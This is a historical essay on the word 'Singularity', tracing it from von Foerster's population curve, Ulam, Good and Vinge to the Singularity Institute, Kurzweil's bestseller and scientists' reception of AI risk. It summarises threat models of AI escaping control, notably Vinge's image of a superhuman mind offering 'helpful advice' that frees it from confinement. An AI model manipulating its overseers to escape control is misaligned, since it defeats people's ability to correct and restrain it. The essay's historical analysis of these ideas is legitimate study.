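# The word "Singularity" and the reception of AI risk research

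## What "the Singularity" meant before it named a movement

"The Singularity" is a name for a future break in human history caused by technology. From 2000 to 2013, the first organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. People still disagree about whether that name, and the movement around it, drew others to serious work on AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including loss of human control) or kept them away.

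The word "singularity" had a precise meaning in mathematics long before anyone applied it to history. In its later use, it has covered at least three different claims. The first, accelerating change, is that technology improves along smooth, roughly exponential curves until it transforms human life. The second, the event horizon, is that nobody can predict what follows once minds smarter than ours exist. The third, the intelligence explosion, is that a machine able to design better machines starts a self-reinforcing rise in intelligence. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the other two.

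### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite, well-behaved value, as 1/x does at x = 0. A quantity that grows over time has a singularity if it reaches infinity at a definite date. Whether it does depends on how its speed of growth changes with its size.

Suppose a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that dx/dt = kx. The solution is x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.01 per year, x doubles about every 69 years and reaches roughly 2.7 after a century.

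If the rate is instead proportional to the square of x, so that dx/dt = kx², then 1/x falls at the constant rate k. It starts at 1/x₀ and reaches zero at time 1/(k·x₀), when x becomes infinite. With the same numbers as before, x reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit before year 100. The curve is a hyperbola. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop being true by the date of its singularity.

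The best-known historical case concerned people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animal populations level off as they grow, because crowding makes competition worse; fruit flies in a milk bottle do this. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, supposed that humans might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards, and might therefore grow faster. The curve that fitted their data best was

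N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. An exponent that close to 1 makes growth very nearly proportional to the square of the population. The typical error was about 7 percent over two thousand years of history, and von Foerster and colleagues wrote of the "interesting singularity" due around 2027. The decimal .87 lands in the middle of November. They announced Friday 13 November 2026, which was also Heinz von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) pointed out.

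It is hard to tell how seriously they meant it. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, noted that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when answering critical letters. The paper itself also suggests that they were not entirely serious, since its formula, run backwards, puts a hypothetical "Adam", the first human being, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

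The formula still performed well for a generation. According to Nautilus, a retrospective essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall found that it beat conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But growth was already slowing, while the formula required it to rise from about 1.6 percent a year in 1963 to about 15 percent in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) uses United Nations figures to show that the actual rate peaked at over 2 percent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020. For mid-2024, the formula gives about 76 billion people. The United Nations (2024) estimated 8.2 billion and expected a peak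 of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Population had grown largely because fewer children died. That source of growth runs out when child deaths become rare, and parents then usually choose smaller families. More people therefore stopped leading to faster growth, a change that nobody could have foreseen from the model's good fit to two millennia of data. Anyone who proposes a self-reinforcing process in technology must likewise consider whether each step will keep working at levels nobody has yet observed.

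### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The word had already appeared in a remark about the human future two years before the doomsday paper. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is a memorial article on the mathematician, who had died the year before. Stanislaw Ulam had been his friend for some 25 years, and in a few pages on von Neumann's conversation he recalled a talk that centred on the ever faster progress of technology and on changes in how people live. Both trends made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

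Much of the later history depends on this one sentence, which is weak evidence. Ulam wrote it from memory, without quotation marks, and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but it is not known whether either meant it technically. The sentence is about the speed of progress and does not mention thinking machines.

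The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the end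 of the twentieth century.

Good qualified his line about the last invention by requiring that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often stop just before this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also leaves it out, which is odd because the institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, exists to work on keeping such machines under control.

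Good called the process an explosion, not a singularity, and gave no equation for it. Whether it would be a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on how long each design takes. If every machine is twice as capable as its predecessor and takes just as long to design, capability grows exponentially but never reaches infinity. If the first design takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same doublings would bring capability to infinity in two years, though in reality some physical limit would intervene. Capability x grows at a rate of kx in the first case and kx² in the second, and Good's verbal argument does not settle which is closer to the truth.

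The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word with machine intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk given in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come about through computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge called the event "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had felt its effect first, according to Vinge, because their job was to extrapolate and more and more of them ran into an opaque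 wall across the future.

Vinge quoted both of the earlier texts. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. A few pages later, Vinge imagined a future in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, and wrote that there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". This is a different essence, since a superhuman mind could exist without a runaway. Vinge based the date on a third idea, the steady curve of progress in hardware. All three of the later senses are present in this talk, and Vinge did not separate them.

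The talk also warned about AI, so the term "Singularity" was associated with that warning from very early on, well before an organisation took the name. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and humanity's physical extinction was one possible outcome. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a mind locked up, and asked the audience to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. Strict built-in rules, he argued, would make a machine less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He thought laws would not stop the research either, because the military and economic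 advantage was too great.

### Three schools

By 2007 this mixture of meanings had begun to irritate people who used the word professionally. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), tried to separate the meanings in an essay on its blog. The essay divides talk of the Singularity into three schools and distinguishes a modest "core" claim from a "strong" one in each.

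The core claim of the accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky associated above all with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people should expect more change in the future than they have seen in their own lives. Instead, they expect about as much. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

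The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that human brains have produced every advance so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be far stranger than a world with better gadgets. The school's strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, to know what a superhuman mind will do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is.

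Yudkowsky, like Good, belongs to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This continues until the process produces superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains) and reaches physical limits.

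Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would then move at machine speed, faster than the old trend. The essay does not work out the conflict between the strong event horizon and strong intelligence explosion claims, which is milder. But someone who expects a rapid rise to superintelligence that stops at the limits of physics is still making a forecast about a period that, under the strong event horizon claim, is entirely unpredictable.

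In the essay, Yudkowsky also complained of a "dreaded fourth meaning", in which the Singularity is some unspecified huge event that a group of nerds believes in as a kind of religion. This meaning has no premises or conclusion, and he thought people picked it up by reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

### What an argument for AI risk depends on

The case for AI risk does not rest equally on the three schools, and it does not need Kurzweil's curves. In a short statement of its position, the Singularity Institute said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would take new insight and would not simply "fall to Moore's Law". If the curves flattened tomorrow, the danger might come later, but the reasons for expecting it would be the same. The curves help estimate the date, which is also how Vinge had used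 them.

Arguments for AI risk do not need the strong event horizon claim, and it would undermine them. If nobody can know anything about what a superhuman mind will do, nobody has grounds to expect a catastrophe from it, or to believe that work done now could make one less likely. The Deep Blue comparison gives the event horizon school less support than it seems to, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence who will win the game. Arguments for AI risk likewise concern the outcome when a very capable system pursues a goal that people do not share, and do not specify the steps that lead to it.

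The danger that the Singularity Institute described does not require an intelligence explosion, although many writers treat one as central. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion "is now often known as" the singularity, and the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, gives it as the sense that mainly concerns the site. The institute dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their masters. It located the threat in indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and AI systems may have other uses for those resources. This threat requires AI that is capable enough to take the resources and has aims that leave people out. AI could become that capable over thirty years of ordinary engineering. Vinge's story of the prisoner does not require an explosion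 either, since the only advantage in it is speed of thought.

An intelligence explosion would make the risk more urgent. If capability rose from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks, people would have little time to notice that a system had the wrong aims and no second chance to correct it. There would also be a fair chance of one system getting ahead of every institution that might restrain it. If the rise took decades, people could learn from smaller failures first. Someone who finds the explosion implausible therefore has a reason to be less alarmed, perhaps much less, but not yet a reason to dismiss the risk.

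### Which sense came first

A recurring complaint is that "the Singularity" once had a serious meaning, about minds greater than ours, and that popularisers turned it into a slogan about gadgets improving ever faster. Yudkowsky supported this complaint with the usual historical claim, that the word's original meaning is the event horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word".

Accelerating change is arguably the oldest sense of "singularity". Ulam's sentence is 35 years older than Vinge's talk and is about accelerating progress, as Vinge acknowledged. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues used the word for a growth curve that ended on a specific date. Ulam's remark does also describe a point beyond which human affairs could not continue, which is at least related to the event horizon, and it offers no exponential curves or timetable. Vinge can fairly take credit for the capital letter, which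 made the word the name of one particular event caused by superhuman minds. But the texts do not support the stronger claim that accelerating change is a late corruption of a purer idea. If any sense came late, it is the intelligence explosion, the one AI risk researchers care about most. That idea goes back to Good, but it had its own name for decades before people began to call it the singularity.

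In the rest of this report, a use of "Singularity" counts as a distortion if it leads people to mistake one claim for another. Which meaning came first is a poor test, because words often change meaning without doing any harm.

By this standard, some loose uses are harmless. An Economist article, which Ámbito published in Spanish as *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan*, covered a conference in Vienna that marked von Foerster's date in November 2026. It reports that experts have warned of a "singularity" in AI since the 1960s. The history is slightly off, because Good's word was "explosion". But the article immediately explains that "singularity" means machines improving themselves at an accelerating pace, so no reader will come away with the wrong claim.

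Other uses fail the test even when the speaker is careful about dates and data. Andrey Korotayev identified one of Kurzweil's in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Kurzweil calls the acceleration of history exponential, but an exponential curve has no singularity. Korotayev then took a list of evolutionary and historical milestones that Kurzweil had plotted and found that it fits almost perfectly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who draw up such lists remember recent events better than remote ones, so the milestones will cluster towards the present whatever the real pace of history. Korotayev himself expected no leap in 2029. He thought the date more likely marks the point where the pace begins to slow, as with population. A reader who hears only that "the Singularity" is due in 2029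 cannot tell whether the speaker means a property of a fitted curve, the arrival of superhuman minds or the start of a slowdown.

For AI risk, the most serious mistakes come from confusing Kurzweil's curves with Good's intelligence explosion. Someone may see one of Kurzweil's predicted dates pass and conclude that Good's argument has failed, though it never relied on the curves. The opposite mistake is to treat decades of steadily faster chips as evidence that a machine will one day redesign itself, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

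## How a movement took the name and a bestseller changed its meaning, 2000–2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began as an attempt to cause the Singularity soon. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was 20. A small online movement was behind the institute. It had grown out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The movement's mailing list opened in March 1999, and the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), proposed that members pool their time, brains, influence and money towards "the common goal of reaching the Singularity".

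Mark Plus coined the movement's label, "Singularitarian", but did little with it. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum wiki, Yudkowsky recalled asking Plus for "ownership of the word" and getting it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then narrowed the term, which had covered anyone who believed a Singularity was coming, to a person who thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology "and who works to that end".

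Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He expected it to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. The *Principles* argue that somebody will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people can only choose which comes first, and that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. They also argue that a ban on nanotechnology wouldn't help, because rogue states and terrorists would develop it anyway and legislators would go on to restrict AI as well. Meanwhile, 150,000 people were dying every day. The *Principles* therefore conclude that humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity "as fast as possible".

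The argument depends on superintelligences having a conscience, and Yudkowsky knew they might not. In the same text, he acknowledged that they might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for "spare atoms", a danger close to the one the institute would later warn about. But in 2000 he did not consider even certain extermination a decisive objection, because dying in the creation of something better struck him as less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

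*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned this into a schedule, with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. It treated Good's intelligence explosion as an engineering project: building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly. Volunteers would write the core of the program as open-source software, companies would use it to find bugs and make programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for better versions. A non-profit institute would fund the first prototype and the last stage, and would seek its own funding from "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley". The other conditions for a safe path included no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity".

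Most of the plan was obsolete within months, because Yudkowsky decided that a small private team might be able to build the seed AI alone, but the goal stayed the same. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity in 2001, it gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, posted the notice under the title *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

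### The turn to risk

The institute, now called MIRI, says that its founders wanted to speed up AI because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality, and that it shifted its focus to safety around 2003 (MIRI 2024). Yudkowsky dates his own change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing what they would have done if built. He had long conceded in argument that things could go wrong, but he had not believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me" even if he had good reasons for pressing on. He concluded that he had to stop until he knew it was safe to continue.

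Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory six years later, when he was teaching others how to change their minds, and it is tidier than the documents. By April 2001, the date of the surviving revision of the *Principles*, he already wrote in the past tense of having been "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical", though he still thought this was probably true. That June he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which runs to nearly 280 pages. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals make it benevolent. The institute therefore worked on the safety of its AI for a year or more while still intending to build it as soon as it could. Its later change seems to have been mainly in its willingness to wait.

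Outsiders had little chance of noticing that the institute had changed its aim. *The Singularity Institute* (2004), a post on Nicolas Nova's blog, quoted the institute's website, which in April 2004, well after the change, still called it a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Until 2006, the institute's tax filings gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The mission statement did not mention improving humanity's odds of survival until 2010. The name had suited the founders' first aim quite well, but they gave up that aim after about three years and kept the name for another ten.

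### A word already on the move

Yudkowsky had worried from the start about losing control of the word. "History shows that any concept this powerful is easily distorted, or even hijacked," he wrote in the *Principles*. He had in mind mystics and people who wanted godhood for themselves alone. He didn't mind if a believer thought the Singularity was the biblical Armageddon, as long as the believer kept quiet about it. The fear of looking like a sect also appeared early. In September 2000, when somebody in the mailing-list thread *Simplify! A modest proposal* suggested that believers call themselves "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap and added, "This is not a cult."

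In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed *The True Name of the Singularity*, a letter in which Yudkowsky objected to a columnist who had equated the Singularity with the rapid pace of change. That was not the historical meaning, he wrote, "although nowadays it's often used that way". Kurzweil's new website, launched within the following year, defined it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures "the fabric of human history". Accelerating change was therefore a common sense of the word before the institute existed, and five years before the book usually blamed for changing its meaning. The *Principles* themselves accepted people who used the word this way. The book made one existing sense of the word famous.

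Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in September 2005 and became a bestseller. Its central idea, the "law of accelerating returns", is a version of accelerating change that also explains why the curve should stay smooth. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. As it levels off, people look harder for a successor, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Together, the successive S-curves form one smooth exponential. Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by around 2020. He predicted that brain scans would show researchers how to use it, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's.

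Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all the human brains of 2005. He chose that year because he judged that this would be enough to count as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". James Williams, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, quoted a vaguer definition, in which the Singularity is a "future period" of very rapid change. Vinge had thought the future beyond the Singularity was impossible to foresee, but Kurzweil made detailed predictions. He wrote that tiny robots in the blood would let people eat what they liked and stay thin, that it would be possible to copy a mind into a computer by about 2040, and that people and machines would gradually merge.

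Kurzweil wrote at length about the dangers of engineered diseases and runaway nanotechnology, but Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that he did not give AI comparable treatment. Kurzweil's main defence against dangerous AI was for society to cultivate liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, because machine intelligence would be part of society and would "reflect our values". The Singularity Institute now existed to work on the problem of whether it would do so, but the book that introduced most readers to the Singularity treated that problem as one that a decent society would largely solve through its own values.

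### How people read the book

Transhumanists found little new in *The Singularity Is Near*. A reviewer who signs as Reason suggested, in *Reading "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), that Kurzweil might have called it "The Modern Futurist Consensus: a Review", and thought its real use was to give the whole collection of ideas "a unifying, easily-marketed theme". Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, also thought Kurzweil had gathered every strand of the idea and brought it to a wide audience, and he expected the book to be among the most cited of the decade. Reviewers in newspapers and journals were entertained but mostly unpersuaded. In *Nature*, the physicist Paul Davies called it a "breathless romp" to be read with a great deal of skepticism, and Alex Beam of *The Boston Globe* compared its future to the Christian Rapture.

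The economist John Quiggin took more trouble than most. His first reaction, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), was that the book had "a high nonsense to signal ratio", and he reported that the general response had been a polite version of "bollocks". A week later, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), he was still unpersuaded about biology and nanotechnology. Outside computing, he thought, progress had slowed to a crawl. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. (A reader replied that publishing contracts were to blame for that, and technology was not.)

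But Quiggin thought the argument from ever cheaper computing deserved an answer, and his answer depended on the elasticity of demand, or how much more computing people buy as its price falls. If a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy less than 1 percent more, computing takes up a shrinking share of the economy, ends up almost free, and stops adding to growth. If they buy more than 1 percent more, its share keeps rising, and more and more of the economy improves as fast as computer chips do. Communications had already gone from productivity growth of 4 or 5 percent a year to technical progress of about 70 percent. Growth stays near its usual 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to one, a balance Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed that it was a bit above one. So he would not rule out very fast growth, and thought even a small chance of it worth planning for, although for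 the time being the Singularity was "best considered as science fiction".

Quiggin reviewed the book fairly and was willing to follow an odd idea a long way, but he never raised the possibility that the machines might be dangerous. The book had given him little reason to. One of the first people to reply was named Tyler Emerson, as was the Singularity Institute's executive director. He argued that computing had grown exponentially for a hundred years, through five different kinds of hardware, and that anyone who expected it to slow down needed extraordinary evidence. Another commenter answered that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. If Emerson was the institute's director, he was defending Kurzweil's curves even though the institute's own case for AI risk did not depend on them.

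Kurzweil's book also broadened the word "Singularitarian", which Yudkowsky had narrowed. It has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and, as LessWrong notes, used the term without Yudkowsky's principles. For Kurzweil, a Singularitarian was anyone who understood the Singularity and had reflected on what it meant for his or her own life, with no work required. Michael Anissimov, who handled the institute's advocacy and later its media relations, complained that the word "Singularity" had lost any useful meaning. His job was to explain the word to the public, so his complaint is better evidence of confusion than the usual complaints from purists, though it is still one person's impression.

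### Seven Summits and a university

The institute had meanwhile tied itself more closely to Kurzweil. In May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University, with him and the investor Peter Thiel. It ran the event every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of these organisations by Joshua Fox, a supporter, calls the Summit the institute's "premier PR mechanism". By appearing on its stage, well-known people vouched for the institute's seriousness, though not necessarily for its views.

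Many of the Summit's speakers were well known. Speakers at the first Summit included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007 and again in 2012, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker also took part. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year, as well as James Randi, a stage magician who exposed psychics, and Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of parrots.

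Fox considers the Summit "always off-topic" for the institute. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and even the institute's own people often talked about how to think clearly instead of about AI. The speaker lists support this, since Kurzweil is on all seven and Yudkowsky is missing from the one for 2008. Ben Goertzel spoke four years running and was for a time the institute's director of research, but he did not accept its main claim. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he agreed that advanced AI carried risks, possibly even to human existence, but said he had found no clear logical argument for the institute's much stronger belief that such AI would very probably end humanity unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe.

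A conference needs some disagreement, and Goertzel's was at least about AI risk. The bigger problem was that most of the programme had nothing to do with the subject. A visitor could spend two days at an event run by the world's first AI risk organisation and leave thinking it was about longer lives and better gadgets.

Singularity University, which began in 2008 with Kurzweil as its driving force, taught people about new technology and encouraged them to use it for humanity's benefit. It was separate from the institute, and in Fox's account the two had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky called the university's activities "technoyay". Fox at first argued that it had little to do with the Singularity even as Kurzweil defined it, since it taught the technology of the next few years and not the transformation of the 2040s. A reader objected that accelerating change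 has to pass through the next few years to reach the 2040s. Fox conceded that the word now covered technological progress in general, so the university was indeed doing "Singularity work". Its graduates had begun to say that they had been "at Singularity last week", as others might say they had been at Harvard.

Fox heard of no quarrels between the two bodies, "just confusion from those who were not in the know". There was some confusion inside the institute too. Kurzweil was nominally on its board for a few years up to 2010. Someone who had looked through the minutes replied to Fox that Kurzweil was unaware of this for most of that time because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

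### Headlines, films and a magazine cover

Press reports on the Summits often raised the institute's question, though not in its terms. The *San Francisco Chronicle* previewed the first one under the headline "Smarter than thou?" and the Associated Press covered the second with "What will happen when machines outthink us?" In 2008 the technology site *The Inquirer* reported a talk by Intel's Justin Rattner as "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end". An institute with a handful of staff probably could not have got the subject into the news without a conference.

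Longer treatments focused on Kurzweil. Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man*, which followed him around the world, reached American audiences in February 2011. That same month, *Time* put the Singularity on its cover as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The date was Kurzweil's, and immortality was his most eye-catching promise. Eleven years after Yudkowsky had hoped there would be no television fads, one of the most widely read magazines in the United States presented the Singularity as the date when death would end. Doug Wolens's film *The Singularity* (2012) represented the institute's ideas better, with a segment on the intelligence explosion, but an independent documentary could not reach nearly as many people.

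### Money and recruits

The institute raised money under the Singularity name. From December 2005 to February 2006, Thiel matched gifts to the institute up to a total of $100,000 in the Singularity Challenge, and joined its board of advisors. Five years later, Edwin Evans and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn provided matching funds for a second Singularity Challenge, which offered up to $125,000. The *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of the whole field in these years, when it was closely tied to transhumanism. Singularity University also later paid to take over the Summit.

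It is hard to credit the Summits with attracting the donors, because Thiel's campaign ended three months before the first one and Tallinn offered matching funds the winter before he first spoke at one. Thiel's support came three months after Kurzweil's book. It also followed the institute's move from Atlanta to the Bay Area, which put it among the rich technologists whom *The Plan to Singularity* aimed to win over. Any of these could have mattered, or none, and neither man's gifts show that the word "Singularity" persuaded him. More plausibly, an audience already fond of futurism made such donors easier to find.

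The testimony on recruits is anecdotal and mostly from one online discussion, but it is fairly consistent. Fox had discovered the institute in 2005 by stumbling on its website, and assumed that others would do the same. Someone from the institute replied that many useful people, including Evans, had come through its writings on AI, "but not enough of them". Its work on high technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future in "non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore turned to writing about how to reason well, and in 2009 he set up LessWrong. Fox came to agree that this had worked far better. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first encountered it through LessWrong, and at least four of its major donors in 2013 had done so through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded boy wizard.

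These later channels did not depend on the word "Singularity", and a Harry Potter story exceeded the expectations set for seven conferences. This comparison somewhat understates the name's contribution, because futurists had funded the institute in its first years, and the institute employed Yudkowsky while he wrote. By the end of the period, even friends of the institute doubted that the Summit was worth holding. One past donor, who now expected to give more, was delighted to see it end. He wrote that it had been bizarre to give the time to people "who didn't really agree with us".

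## How scientists and philosophers received the idea, 2008–2012

Scientists who wrote about the Singularity in these years usually had Kurzweil's book in mind. Many disliked the talk of living forever or distrusted the people who hoped for it. Others doubted that computers would match the brain any time soon. Fewer asked whether machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, or whether people might lose control of them, although the case for AI risk depends far more on those questions.

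### Engineers and immortality

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. Glenn Zorpette's introductory essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, takes its title from the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. People had already nicknamed the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks", and Zorpette thought the name fair. Believers in the Singularity hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and predicted that this would become possible within "a period so conveniently short" that they would live to benefit.

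Zorpette nevertheless described the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and thought somebody would eventually build a conscious machine. Three of his contributors, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were also confident that machines would become conscious, but much less hopeful that anyone then alive would be able to transfer their mind into one. The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to the exponential curves and found the whole story dramatic, simple and wrong. Zorpette gave one sentence to the possibility that people might become the machines' prey and left it to science fiction, so an engineer could agree with all of Zorpette's essay without having an opinion on AI risk.

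The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar reaction to Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he allowed that people might build superintelligent AI within a century. But he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that it was no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or disease.

Science journalist John Horgan wrote IEEE Spectrum's article on the brain, *The Consciousness Conundrum*, which argued that the brain was far too complex for anyone to replicate soon. The same year, he interviewed Yudkowsky for the video site Bloggingheads.tv. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly "because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil.

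For the later article, Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his views differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky repeated his old objection to using Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive. He also didn't expect people and machines to merge on the way to the first superhuman intelligence, and he thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than in the following forty years. Finally, he thought that a good outcome would take hard work, and that it was false to tell people they were heading for wonderful times by default. This last difference is the one that matters for AI risk, and an interviewer who took him for Kurzweil's follower would have had no reason to ask about it. Yudkowsky added that he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings, but the article's subtitle still referred to his "idiosyncratic vision of the Singularity".

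This is only one incident, but Horgan admitted the mistake himself, and he was already familiar with the subject. The word may not have been the only cause, since Yudkowsky's institute had also featured Kurzweil as a speaker every year.

### The panel at Asilomar

AI researchers took up the question of control more directly. In 2008 the president of their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, and none came from the Singularity Institute. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited Good and Vinge and asked the panel to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines.

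Most of the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison, writing that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers found progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

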